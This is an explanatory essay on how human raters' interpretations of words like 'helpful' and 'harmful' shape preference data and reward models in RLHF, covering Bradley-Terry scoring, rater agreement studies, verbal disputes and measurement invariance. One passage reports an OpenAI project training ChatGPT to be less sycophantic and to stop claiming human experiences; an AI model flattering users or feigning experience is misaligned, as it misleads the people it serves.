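# How rater background and interpretation of instructions affect preference data and reward models

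## How human judgements become a reward model

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. After this stage, called pretraining, the model contains a lot of information and writes fluently, but has no particular tendency to answer questions well. A later stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant, which requires a standard for what a good answer is. One way to get that standard is to have people read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give any reply a score. They then train the assistant to write replies that score well. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

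The people who choose between replies are called raters. The record of their choices is preference data, and the language model that learns to earn a high score is the policy. Raters follow written instructions that rely heavily on a few everyday words, such as "helpful" and "harmful", to describe which reply to choose. People may interpret these words differently. If their interpretations vary with their backgrounds, some of a finished assistant's habits could depend on who happened to rate the replies.

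### From instructions to comparisons

The method comes from work on simulated robots and Atari video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to teach behaviours such as a backflip, which anyone can recognise but is very hard to define in code. Their contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and said which clip they preferred, usually within three to five seconds. About an hour of this was enough to teach the new behaviours. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found them easier to give in some domains.

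People are more likely to disagree about whether a paragraph is helpful than about whether a robot has done a backflip. OpenAI needed judgements of helpfulness when, after trials on summarising text, it applied the method to its general-purpose model GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. A screening test favoured people who were good at spotting sensitive content and who agreed with the researchers on a practice task. The researchers wrote detailed instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

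The raters first wrote sample answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine replies. A ranking of four replies contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the rankings produced many more comparisons than there were prompts. To save money, the researchers had only one person judge most of the comparisons.

Anthropic, another AI company, ran a looser version in the same year. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recruited raters mainly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Raters chatted with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. When the researchers reviewed their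 workforce, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers decided whom to keep mostly by how well people wrote, without checking how they rated, and let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Raters could also indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

For example, such raters might see a message from a user whose father has died and who asks what to do about his bank account. Reply A lists the steps in order, from notifying the bank to closing the account, with the documents needed for each. Reply B offers condolences, gives one first step (ring the bank and report the death) and offers to go through the rest whenever the user is ready. Two raters have the same instruction, to pick the more helpful reply. One picks A because the user asked a practical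 question and A answers it in full. The other picks B, reasoning that somebody in the first days of grief cannot do much with a list of documents but could manage one phone call. Neither rater has been careless, but the dataset records only which reply each one picked, without their reasons.

### From comparisons to scores

To turn such lines into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

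P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The left side of the equation is the probability that a rater picks reply A over reply B. On the right side, r(A) and r(B) are numbers that score the two replies. A reply's score depends on the message it answers, so the same words can score well for one question and badly for another. The function σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), where e is about 2.718. It converts the difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability that a rater picks A is 50%. It is 73% if A scores one point higher than B, 95% if A scores three points higher, and 27% if A scores one point lower. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

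A reward model's predictions about which of two responses a rater will prefer depend only on the difference between the responses' scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading it as an absolute measuring device.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer unknown scores from the recorded choices. The reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced so that it outputs a single number instead of words. It scores both replies in a pair, and the training program computes a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), using the natural logarithm. The penalty is 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.05 when the chosen reply is three points ahead, and 3.05 when it is three points behind. The program adjusts the model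 slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats this over the whole dataset.

Once the scores predict the raters' choices reasonably well, the policy can be trained without further ratings. It writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. After the full training procedure, raters preferred the replies of a small InstructGPT model (OpenAI's name for the trained models) to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels for the reinforcement learning step, so the reward model scored replies far beyond the cases raters saw. If a reward model scores A above B for the bereaved user, the policy may well learn to itemise its answers in conversations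 that no rater ever read.

The score r(A) depends only on the message and the reply, not on the rater, so the same score has to account for everyone's choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes the classical approach as a single reward function shared by all raters, and contrasts it with a version in which each type of person has their own. With a single score, raters can disagree only by chance. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), this requires that a randomly drawn rater's judgement carry a random bias with the same bell-shaped distribution for every message and every pair of replies. A pair that leaves everyone unsure then looks the same as a pair that splits raters into two firm camps. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. That allowance for slips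 is reasonable for judging backflips, but it doesn't account for two people who understand the question differently.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model as input. The rater's identity is one of its main examples. In the bank-account case, the reward model receives two contradictory choices, and from those alone it can do no better than score A and B equally, as it would if both raters had chosen at random. Collecting more choices of the same kind does not show which rater wanted what. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, cites a proof that choices between two replies cannot reveal the mix of preferences in a varied pool of raters; they have to rank three or more replies to reveal it.

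In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says the single number reflects many things, including helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and the interface they used. The assumption that all this fits on one scale is much older than language models. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace it back through Bentham's calculus of pleasures to early probability theory, and note that a minority of economists never accepted it.

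A one-score model can still predict raters' choices well. Bai and colleagues compared their reward models' predictions with raters' actual choices and found that the two matched very closely for models trained on the helpfulness data alone. They add the condition that the eventual users resemble the raters. A close match across the pool also doesn't show that the model predicts each rater's choices accurately. If 70 of 100 raters would always pick A and the other 30 would always pick B, a 70% forecast for A is correct for the pool but wrong for each rater, whose chance of picking A is either 100% or 0%.

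OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A second group from the same vendors, whom the researchers had not screened, reached 77%. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four-fifths of their raters, the models predicted those raters' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining raters' choices 69.6% of the time. This small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the raters shared, at least among 40 people whom one company had selected and trained. At Anthropic, where raters had more freedom, they agreed with the researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. A single shared score is therefore a fair first approximation, and the dispute is over the sizeable minority of cases where raters disagree.

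### Human preference data in 2026

Human choices are now one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and programming, developers can check an answer against a known solution or run the code, and use the result as the reward. *RubricHub* (2026) points out that this works well only for tasks with a clear ground truth. For open-ended tasks, many developers have turned to rubrics, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as explicit written criteria that a language model marks one by one before a program combines the marks into a score. In AI feedback, a language model picks the better reply instead of a human rater.

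Developers still want preferences for questions that have no answer key, such as the bereaved user's. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a trade-off in which reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but narrow. There is still a market for human data. Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000, and he reports that Arena, a company that grew out of a public leaderboard where visitors choose between two models' replies, reached annualised revenue of roughly $100 million in 2026. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", which would cover both human and machine choices.

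Preference data also influences models indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented training recipe, collected no new labels for its final stage and trained against an existing open reward model, so its policy inherits any leanings that reward model has. Rubric-based training can depend on preference data too. *C2* (2026) uses it to train both the model that writes the rubrics and the model that applies them. Rubric criteria can also be as open to interpretation as the older instructions to raters. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese model, judge chat data on qualities such as expressiveness and creativity, and a person or model still has to decide what counts as expressive. How much human choices shape any leading model is mostly guesswork, since companies only partly document these practices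 and, according to Lambert, normally don't publish their instructions to raters.

### The argument in four premises

The intended meaning of *helpful* is what the people who wrote the instructions meant by it, and the received meaning is what a given rater takes it to mean. Raters' backgrounds may shape reward models by affecting the received meaning.

1. Evaluative words, the words in the instructions that name the quality to judge, leave room for interpretation. *Helpful*, *harmful*, *safe* and *appropriate* are all of this kind. A developer will object that good instructions can close the gap with definitions and worked examples.
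2. Raters fill that room differently, so that one word has several received meanings. The rival explanation is that they understand the question in the same way and either hold different values or make random mistakes.
3. The differences go with the raters' background (their country, age, gender, ethnicity, education, class or religion) and with their dispositions, meaning lasting attitudes and traits such as politics, personality or experience of abuse. Sceptics answer that demographics explain little of how people rate.
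4. A reward model that learns from the pooled judgements takes these differences over, unless, as critics of this last step suspect, its leanings come mainly from pretraining.

A developer's options for dealing with the problem depend on the second premise. If the two raters of the bank-account replies disagree about what *helpful* means, adding a sentence to the instructions that says whether to judge completeness or fit to the user's state of mind might resolve the disagreement. If both take it to mean "what leaves this user best off" but one gives more weight to comfort, rewording the instructions won't help, and the developer has to choose whose priorities the assistant should follow.

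The worry about pretraining is based on how developers build reward models. OpenAI's reward model began as a version of GPT-3, so it had already been trained on a large amount of internet text, with whatever leanings that text has, before it scored any replies.

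## What words such as "helpful" and "harmful" leave open

The first premise is that evaluative words leave room for interpretation, as almost all everyday words do. This matters only if a word like "helpful" doesn't settle which reply is better in many pairs, and the developers' instructions don't settle it either.

### Four decisions behind one word

A rater has to decide which qualities make a reply helpful. In the bank-account example, reply A gives the full list and reply B gives condolences and one first step. A rater who doesn't consider kindness part of helpfulness will ignore the condolences or even mark B down for padding.

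Raters who agree on which qualities make a reply helpful can still weigh them differently, and the word "helpful" doesn't specify the weights. Suppose two raters both take helpfulness to mean completeness and kindness. Both give reply A 9 out of 10 for completeness and 3 for kindness, and both give reply B 3 for completeness and 8 for kindness. If completeness has weight w and kindness has weight 1 − w, A scores 9w + 3(1 − w) and B scores 3w + 8(1 − w), so A wins whenever w is above 5/11, or about 45%. A rater who weighs the two equally picks A by 6 points to 5.5, while one who gives completeness 40% picks B by 6 points to 5.4. The dataset then records opposite choices from two raters who gave each reply the same scores for completeness and kindness.

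Yes-or-no labels and scores also require raters to set a threshold. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the reply names them and warns about the fumes. Two raters may agree that there is a very small chance of someone misusing the list, but to label the reply harmful or harmless, they also need to decide how large a chance is too large. Comparisons avoid part of this problem, because a rater can pick the more harmful of two replies without deciding whether either is harmful.

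Finally, a rater has to judge from somebody's standpoint. The same rater might want the full list if it were her own father, suspect that this particular user would rather have one step, and believe that most people would want the list. The instruction to pick the more helpful reply allows all three standpoints. Choosing one doesn't settle the other decisions, since a rater who takes the user's standpoint still has to guess how much the user cares about completeness.

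### What developers have told raters

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) collects the wording of many instructions issued to raters up to 2023. It sorts them by whether developers named specific qualities or asked broadly for the better reply, and by whether they defined their terms or left raters to interpret them. One public leaderboard let visitors mark either reply as better, call a tie or reject both, without naming specific qualities or defining "better". One research team asked people how far they agreed that a text was "aligned with the human value" of morality, deontology or non-toxicity. Some of them presumably had to guess what deontology, the branch of ethics concerned with duties, meant.

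Bai and colleagues at Anthropic named qualities without defining them. They explained "more helpful and honest" only as "better", so a rater could reasonably count almost any merit towards helpfulness.

Collecting judgements of helpfulness and harm separately spared raters a difficult trade-off. A reply that helps someone plan a bank robbery, for example, is helpful in one sense and harmful in another. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of judgement did much worse than chance on the other. The balance between helpfulness and avoiding harm depended partly on how the researchers mixed the two datasets, although larger reward models were less sensitive to the mix.

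OpenAI told InstructGPT raters to evaluate outputs "to ensure that they are helpful, truthful, and harmless", a line that Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes from a longer set of instructions. OpenAI also used a test to screen applicants. By Coyne's account, those who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time faced a "soft" rejection, and the researchers graded applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts. The raters who passed probably already interpreted these words much as the researchers did, at least on questions like those in the test, so the exact wording mattered less than it would have for an unscreened pool.

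Other developers settled some of the four decisions in writing:

- **Qualities.** When OpenAI trained models to summarise text, it asked raters how good a summary was "given it is X words long", which discouraged them from rewarding length for its own sake. In its later guidelines for summaries of whole books, it even specified a preference for the present tense.
- **Weights.** For WebGPT, a model that looked up answers on the web, OpenAI ranked its criteria in order of priority. It added that irrelevant information could take "higher priority in extreme cases", so raters had to decide what was extreme.
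- **Threshold.** DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked raters whether replies broke particular rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". This is much narrower than "harmful", but a rater could still wonder whether telling a bereaved user to have an account frozen is financial advice.
- **Standpoint.** For its dialogue model LaMDA, Google based its definition of safety on the company's own AI principles. It also told raters to use their common sense.

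A single sentence in the instructions can change which reply a rater prefers. In its guidelines for GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations, DeepMind told raters that "answers which make you read less are better". That would favour the short reply B over the list. The same guidelines included the line "helpful answers are better", which doesn't tell a rater what counts as helpful.

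### OpenAI's rating criteria in 2026

Newer instructions are hard to find, and the best recent evidence is a leak to the technology news site 404 Media of internal documents about an OpenAI project. In the project, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique the replies. Joseph Cox (2026) reported that September, in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, that the contractors are training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users, and to stop presenting itself as a person.

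Two outlets that summarised Cox's reporting give more of the criteria. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, raters first write down what the user was trying to accomplish, then score several versions of the reply from one to seven. OpenAI wants fewer emojis, less "AI-speak" and more restrained, professional language. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that raters judge whether a reply answers the question, but don't check facts beyond obvious mistakes. It also says that ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but not "I know what that's like", because the second claims an experience that the model hasn't had.

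These criteria leave far less to the rater's judgment than "helpful" does. If reply B told the bereaved user "I know what that's like", a rater would have a clear reason to mark it down, however kind it sounded. Writing a summary of the user's goal probably also encourages raters to take the user's point of view.

Raters look for patronising language, among other faults, but two careful people could disagree about whether an offer to take things one step at a time is considerate or patronising. Neither outlet reports a rule for weighing a stiff tone against an incomplete answer, or for telling a five from a six. According to Tom's Hardware, one anonymous rater also complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. If this one person's account is accurate, OpenAI's intended meaning changes over time, and ratings from different months may follow different standards.

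The size of the workforce makes consistency harder. In a follow-up article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) cites an internal document that puts the number of contractors on some OpenAI projects above ten thousand. One chat room was enough for InstructGPT's 40 or so raters. With thousands, a company has to rely much more on written rules and reviewers. OpenAI's projects do employ contractors to review other contractors' submissions.

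### When there is an intended meaning to miss

A rater can misread an instruction only if its writer had a definite meaning in mind. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of collecting judgements. In prescriptive annotation, the developer chooses one view, writes it into guidelines and asks raters to apply it regardless of their own opinions. A social media company does this when it trains software to enforce its content policy. If raters disagree, either somebody applied the guidelines wrongly or the guidelines need work. In descriptive annotation, the developer asks raters for their own views, as a survey would. Differences of opinion are then part of the result, although they are hard to tell apart from careless ratings.

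Röttger and colleagues think either approach can be right for a given purpose. They object to datasets whose makers never chose between the two, because the labels then neither represent a range of views nor apply one view consistently. Anthropic let its raters interpret the words freely, so its data is descriptive under this scheme, and Kirk and colleagues classify it that way.

The distinction leaves out why a developer would want raters' own views. Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, describes three roles raters might have.

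Under extension, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. If the designers would have picked reply A, a rater who picks B has made a mistake, however good her reasons, and the designers can overrule her.

If a rater's judgement is treated as evidence, it gives the designers a reason to change their minds. The evidence may concern a fact. For example, a hospice nurse might choose B because she has seen how little people take in during the first days after a death, and designers who preferred A should take her judgement seriously. The evidence may instead concern what the community thinks, in which case raters are more like poll respondents and need no special knowledge.

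Under the authority model, raters decide what the system should do because of whom they represent. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". The designers have reason to follow the raters' decisions even when they disagree, provided that the raters are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by them. The raters may interpret "harmful" differently from the designers, and that independence can be the reason for asking them. But their interpretation still has to be a reasonable view of harm, which rules out marking a reply as harmful just because it contains a spelling mistake.

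These roles call for different questions. A developer who wants extension can ask raters which reply best fits company policy. One who wants evidence about the community can ask whether most people would find a reply offensive, and one who wants to give raters authority can ask whether the system should be able to produce it. If raters are told only to evaluate whether a reply is offensive, they have to guess which role the developer has in mind, because that instruction fits all three.

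Coyne thinks some raters will likely try to guess what the designers want while others apply their own standards, so the dataset will mix the two. He calls this fragmentation. He thinks OpenAI's "helpful, truthful, and harmless" instruction makes it more likely, and that fragmentation may partly explain why raters so often disagree. He doesn't test the idea, and InstructGPT is not the best example of it, because its screened raters could ask the researchers about hard cases and so had some idea whose standard to apply.

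Anthropic's early data fits none of the roles neatly. Coyne classifies it as evidence, since the researchers hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd" and didn't remove raters for disagreeing. But the researchers also discussed hard cases with raters on Slack, so the ratings partly reflected their own judgement. And a few people produced most of the data, which made them a poor sample of any wider population and even less suited to decide on its behalf. Anthropic deliberately didn't fix a meaning for "helpful", so a rater could hardly misread it, but her interpretation still affected what the model learned.

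Designers can also intend a standard that isn't their own. If OpenAI wanted "harmful" to mean harmful in the eyes of the public, a rater who reported her own view or tried to guess what OpenAI's staff thought would miss the intended meaning. Project Lily seems to combine roles as well. The rules on emojis and forbidden phrases are house style, which fits the extension role. But Mercor, a company that supplies contractors for OpenAI projects, told Cox that it hires experts for their "expertise and judgement", which sounds more like the evidence role. Raters can fill both roles if they know which parts of the job call for their own judgement, and Coyne recommends dividing rating tasks along these lines.

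### Whether rules can close the gap

One argument that instructions will always leave something open comes from political theory. The philosopher Ernesto Laclau used "empty signifier" for a term that people with very different aims can rally around because it has no fixed meaning. Each group then tries to give the term its own meaning. Kirk and colleagues apply the idea to "alignment". Nearly everyone can support aligning AI with human values as long as nobody says which values. But to collect data, developers have to name the qualities they want and find people to judge them, so they decide both which values to use and whose values those are.

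The argument is less convincing for "helpful" than for "alignment". "Helpful" leaves room for interpretation, but it still has some fixed meaning. A reply that explains how to close a gym membership doesn't help the user with the bank account, whoever is rating it. Kirk and colleagues make a more modest claim about such words. They recommend that developers who want raters to apply a single view define the words in detail, and they add that some disagreement will remain even then.

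Drawing on hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a principle can be perfectly clear and still leave open which features of a case matter, how broadly the principle applies and how it weighs against other principles. A developer can write another rule to settle these points, but that rule also needs interpreting.

Suppose OpenAI added a rule to give recently bereaved users one step at a time, which would decide between A and B. If a user then writes that her father died four months ago and that a form is due at the bank tomorrow, someone still has to judge whether four months is recent and whether the deadline matters more than the rule. Razeghi relies on Buyl and colleagues for evidence that such cases are common. They found that stated principles often conflict or fail to favour either reply.

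AI feedback has the same problem. In one version, Constitutional AI, the model chooses between replies using a list of principles that developers write. Coyne points out that the model's interpretation of the words then comes from its pretraining text.

A developer can accept all of this and still think a rule is worth writing even if it doesn't settle every case. Röttger and colleagues have evidence for this. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

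| What raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Question about their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Question about criteria, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Question about criteria, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement of 74% corresponded to a kappa of only 0.20, which implies that the raters would have agreed on about 67% of posts by chance, because one of the two labels was much more common. With detailed guidelines, the rate at which two raters disagreed fell from about 27% to 6%. People who received the short definition agreed about as little as those who gave their personal views, and the posts that caused disagreement didn't differ systematically between the two groups.

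The experiment is small, and a yes-or-no question about hate speech is easier to write rules for than the quality of a conversation. It is much easier to list the groups and kinds of insult that count as hate speech than to list what makes a reply engaging. The Chinese company Baidu gave raters precise definitions of coherence, informativeness, safety and engagingness for its chatbot, but Kirk and colleagues note that agreement stayed low. Röttger and colleagues accept that gaps in guidelines are inevitable, and mention that Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages.

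High agreement shows that raters can apply the view of whoever wrote the guidelines, not that the guidelines are right. A developer wants this under extension, but it would defeat the purpose under authority. The group with the short definition may be the most informative for the first premise, because those raters still seem to have relied on their own views. Anthropic's raters in 2022 had no definition at all.

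## Telling differences of meaning from differences of values and from noise

The second premise, that raters understand the same word differently, predicts low agreement, but low agreement can have other causes. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, some raters given only a short definition may have had different ideas of what hate speech is. Others may have shared an idea of it but judged a post differently, or read it carelessly.

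### Five explanations for one split

Suppose again that one rater picks the full list for the bereaved user (reply A) and another picks the condolences and first step (reply B). They may have understood the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean complete and the other easy to act on. Or they may have understood it the same way but held different values, with one caring more about the user's time and the other about her distress.

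Another possibility is that one of the raters could easily have picked the other reply on another day. Perhaps she had never considered how an assistant should talk to the bereaved, so she formed a judgement on the spot and picked B because she noticed the condolences first. If the previous question had been about tax, she might have been thinking about completeness and picked A. Perhaps she has no opinion about the two replies (a "non-attitude"), but the form requires an answer. Or perhaps she preferred A and made a slip, such as clicking the wrong button.

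*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies the ideas of non-attitudes and of judgements built on the spot, both from older research on surveys and decisions, to preference data. It cites Converse, who found in 1964 that when the same people answered the same political question months apart, their two answers were often barely related. People without an opinion tend to answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. People also make different choices when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of the equivalent 10% mortality rate.

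Ghafouri and colleagues write a rater's underlying preference as θ, which can be 0, 1 or ∅ (no preference). The recorded answer depends on θ and on the conditions c, such as the wording, the timing and the order of the replies. Suppose θ = 1 means that the rater prefers A. A recorded choice of A could then come from a rater with θ = 1, from one with θ = ∅ who guessed, or from one with θ = 0 whom the conditions led to choose A. Raters seldom judge the same reply twice, so most datasets have only one answer under one set of conditions, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

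The cause matters because each one needs a different remedy:

| Cause of the split | What a developer can do |
|---|---|
| Different received meanings | Define the word or ask a more specific question |
| Value difference | Decide whose priorities to follow, or let users choose |
| Judgement built on the spot | Ask in several wordings and orders, and treat the result with caution |
| Non-attitude | Let raters say they have no preference, and drop or downweight guesses |
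| Slip | Check attention and collect more ratings |

A developer that mistakes a misunderstanding for a value difference may build one assistant for people who like lists and another for people who like condolences, when a clearer question would have made the raters agree. If it mistakes a value difference for slips, it will hire more raters and let the majority's priorities win, even though no one decided that they should. If many raters have non-attitudes and guess, their guesses pull the scores of A and B together, as if the two replies were almost equally good.

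Judgements that raters form on the spot are the hardest to deal with. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater would pick A in 75% of contexts, a developer can often treat this as a weak preference for A. They object to doing the same with guesses or with choices that depended on which reply came first.

### Banning the word

Philosophers have a test for separating disagreements about words from other disagreements. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* starts with an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of the squirrel, then to its side, then behind it. People who argue about whether he goes round the squirrel agree on how the two moved.

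Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when the parties disagree about what some expression means and their dispute arises wholly from that. Asking them for definitions often doesn't help, because people can use a word well without being able to define it. He recommends a method of elimination instead:

1. Ban the word.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the parties still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. As a rough guide, it is part of the dispute if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to agree on the original question too.
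3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about something other than words. If there is none, it is almost certainly verbal.

To apply the test to the bank-account replies, someone would ask the two raters to explain their choices without using "helpful" or a synonym such as "useful". They might agree that A contains more of the steps the user will need, that the user is more likely to act on B today, and even that the assistant should send B. The rater who picked A would then explain that she thought the question was about completeness. In that case the dispute was verbal, and a clearer instruction would fix it.

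If the raters disagree about which reply the assistant should send, their disagreement isn't only about the word. They may disagree about a fact, such as how much people can take in soon after a death, which a hospice nurse might be able to settle. If they agree on the facts and still want different replies, their values differ. The test separates disagreements about wording from other disagreements, but raters must be asked further questions to separate disagreements about facts from those about values.

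A dispute can also be partly verbal. Suppose the rater who picked A is persuaded that the assistant should send B, but still calls A "more helpful" because she takes "helpful" to mean "complete." The two raters differed both in their values and in how they understood the word, and persuading her resolved only the difference in values.

Chalmers's variant of the method, which replaces the disputed word with two new ones, is useful when raters consider the same qualities but weigh them differently. For example, "helpful₁" could give completeness and kindness equal weight, while "helpful₂" gives completeness 40% and kindness 60%. With the scores from the earlier example, both raters can agree that A is more helpful₁, by 6 points to 5.5, and that B is more helpful₂, by 6 points to 5.4. They may still disagree about which of the two the assistant should aim for. A rater who will accept whichever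 weights the developer prefers had only understood the word differently, whereas one who insists on her own weights has different values.

Raters can also agree by accident. Chalmers points out that people may accept the same sentence while meaning different things by it. A third rater might pick A because she takes "helpful" to mean polite and thinks a tidy list respects the user's time. The dataset would record her as agreeing with the first rater. Disagreement rates can therefore understate or overstate how much raters' interpretations vary.

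The test has limits. The parties may understand a replacement phrase such as "better off" differently, and then they have to ban that phrase too and repeat the process. Occasionally they have no suitable words left. If a language had only one moral term, banning it would make every moral dispute impossible to state. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English. In preference data, the bigger obstacle is that the test requires questioning the raters, and a finished dataset contains only their choices.

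### Arguing about what "harmful" should mean

Suppose a user asks for a joke about a religious custom, and two raters label the reply. They agree that it will offend some believers and injure nobody. One labels it harmful because she counts offence as a harm, while the other labels it harmless because he counts only injury or loss. They may well also disagree about whether the assistant should tell such jokes, and that may be why each prefers their own definition of "harmful". Asking them to describe the joke's effects without using that word would not reveal this disagreement. They would agree about everything the joke will do, so their dispute would look verbal.

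Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that two people can mean different things by a word such as "good" and still really disagree, because they may be arguing about which concept to use. They are responding to philosophers who have often argued that people who really disagree when they use a word must mean the same thing by it, since otherwise they would be talking past each other. One example is a missionary and a cannibal who apply "good" to very different things but still seem to disagree. Plunkett and Sundell call a dispute about which concept to use a metalinguistic negotiation. It is usually tacit, so they think that even the speakers may not realise they are having one.

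A standard example concerns Secretariat, a champion racehorse. As Landrum describes the debate, people could know everything relevant to whether Secretariat is an athlete and still disagree substantively. For instance, they might disagree about whether a horse deserves the kind of admiration people give to athletes.

Chalmers also notes that a dispute about a word can be worth having, because whether a community counts an act as "torture" can make a grave difference to its attitude to the act. Raters' use of "harmful" has a more direct effect, because developers train the assistant to avoid whatever raters call harmful. A rater who calls the joke harmful therefore helps train the assistant to avoid such jokes, whether or not she thinks of it that way.

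A developer could try to separate the two cases by giving both raters a written definition, for example that a reply is harmful only if it could lead to injury, financial loss or a crime. A rater who had merely misunderstood the word would apply the definition without objection. A rater whose label reflected her values might apply it too. Her label would then change, but she would still object to jokes about religion, and her disagreement would now be with the developer.

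Röttger and colleagues got higher agreement when they gave people detailed guidelines, but for the same reason, this doesn't show that people without the guidelines had misunderstood each other. Some people may have followed the guidelines even though they thought them wrong.

Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, agrees that some disputes about values are metalinguistic, but thinks Plunkett and Sundell get the justification backwards when they say that speakers negotiate the best use of a word based on the social role it already has. He distinguishes a core meaning, the minimum that speakers must share to coordinate. Instructions for poisoning a neighbour probably fall within the core meaning of "harmful" for nearly everyone, but the joke about a religious custom doesn't. If that is right, differences of meaning and of values will tend to occur in the same borderline cases, which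 makes them hard to separate.

### Measurement invariance

Chalmers's test needs a conversation between individuals. With thousands of raters, researchers have to compare groups statistically, and for that they need a precise definition of what it means for a question to work in the same way in each group. The standard definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement invariance, factor analysis and factorial invariance*. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who criticise the practice of giving language models human personality tests, write it as:

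F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), for every value y and every group g

X is the answer a rater gives, such as a helpfulness score from one to seven. ξ (xi) is the rater's underlying judgement of the quality the developer wants to measure, and g is the rater's group, such as a country. F gives the probability of a score at or below each possible value, and the vertical bar means "given". The equation means that once we know how a rater judges a reply on the intended quality, knowing her group doesn't help us predict her score. If it does help, measurement invariance fails.

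A simple model shows what can go wrong:

X = α + λξ + ε

The intercept α raises or lowers all of a group's scores, the loading λ is how much the scores change for each point of underlying judgement, and ε is random error. In country 1, let α be 0 and λ be 1, so a rater whose underlying judgement is 6 gives a score of 6 on average. In country 2, raters score everything a point higher (α = 1), so the same judgement produces a 7. In country 3, "helpful" is partly about politeness, so scores rise only half a point for each point of the intended quality (λ = 0.5, α = 3). A judgement of 6 still produces a 6 there, but a judgement of 2 produces a 4 instead of the 2 it would get in country 1. Comparing countries 1 and 3 only on a reply judged 6 would miss this difference. Researchers sometimes settle for weaker forms of invariance. Countries 1 and 2, for example, satisfy metric invariance, which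 requires equal loadings but allows different intercepts and errors.

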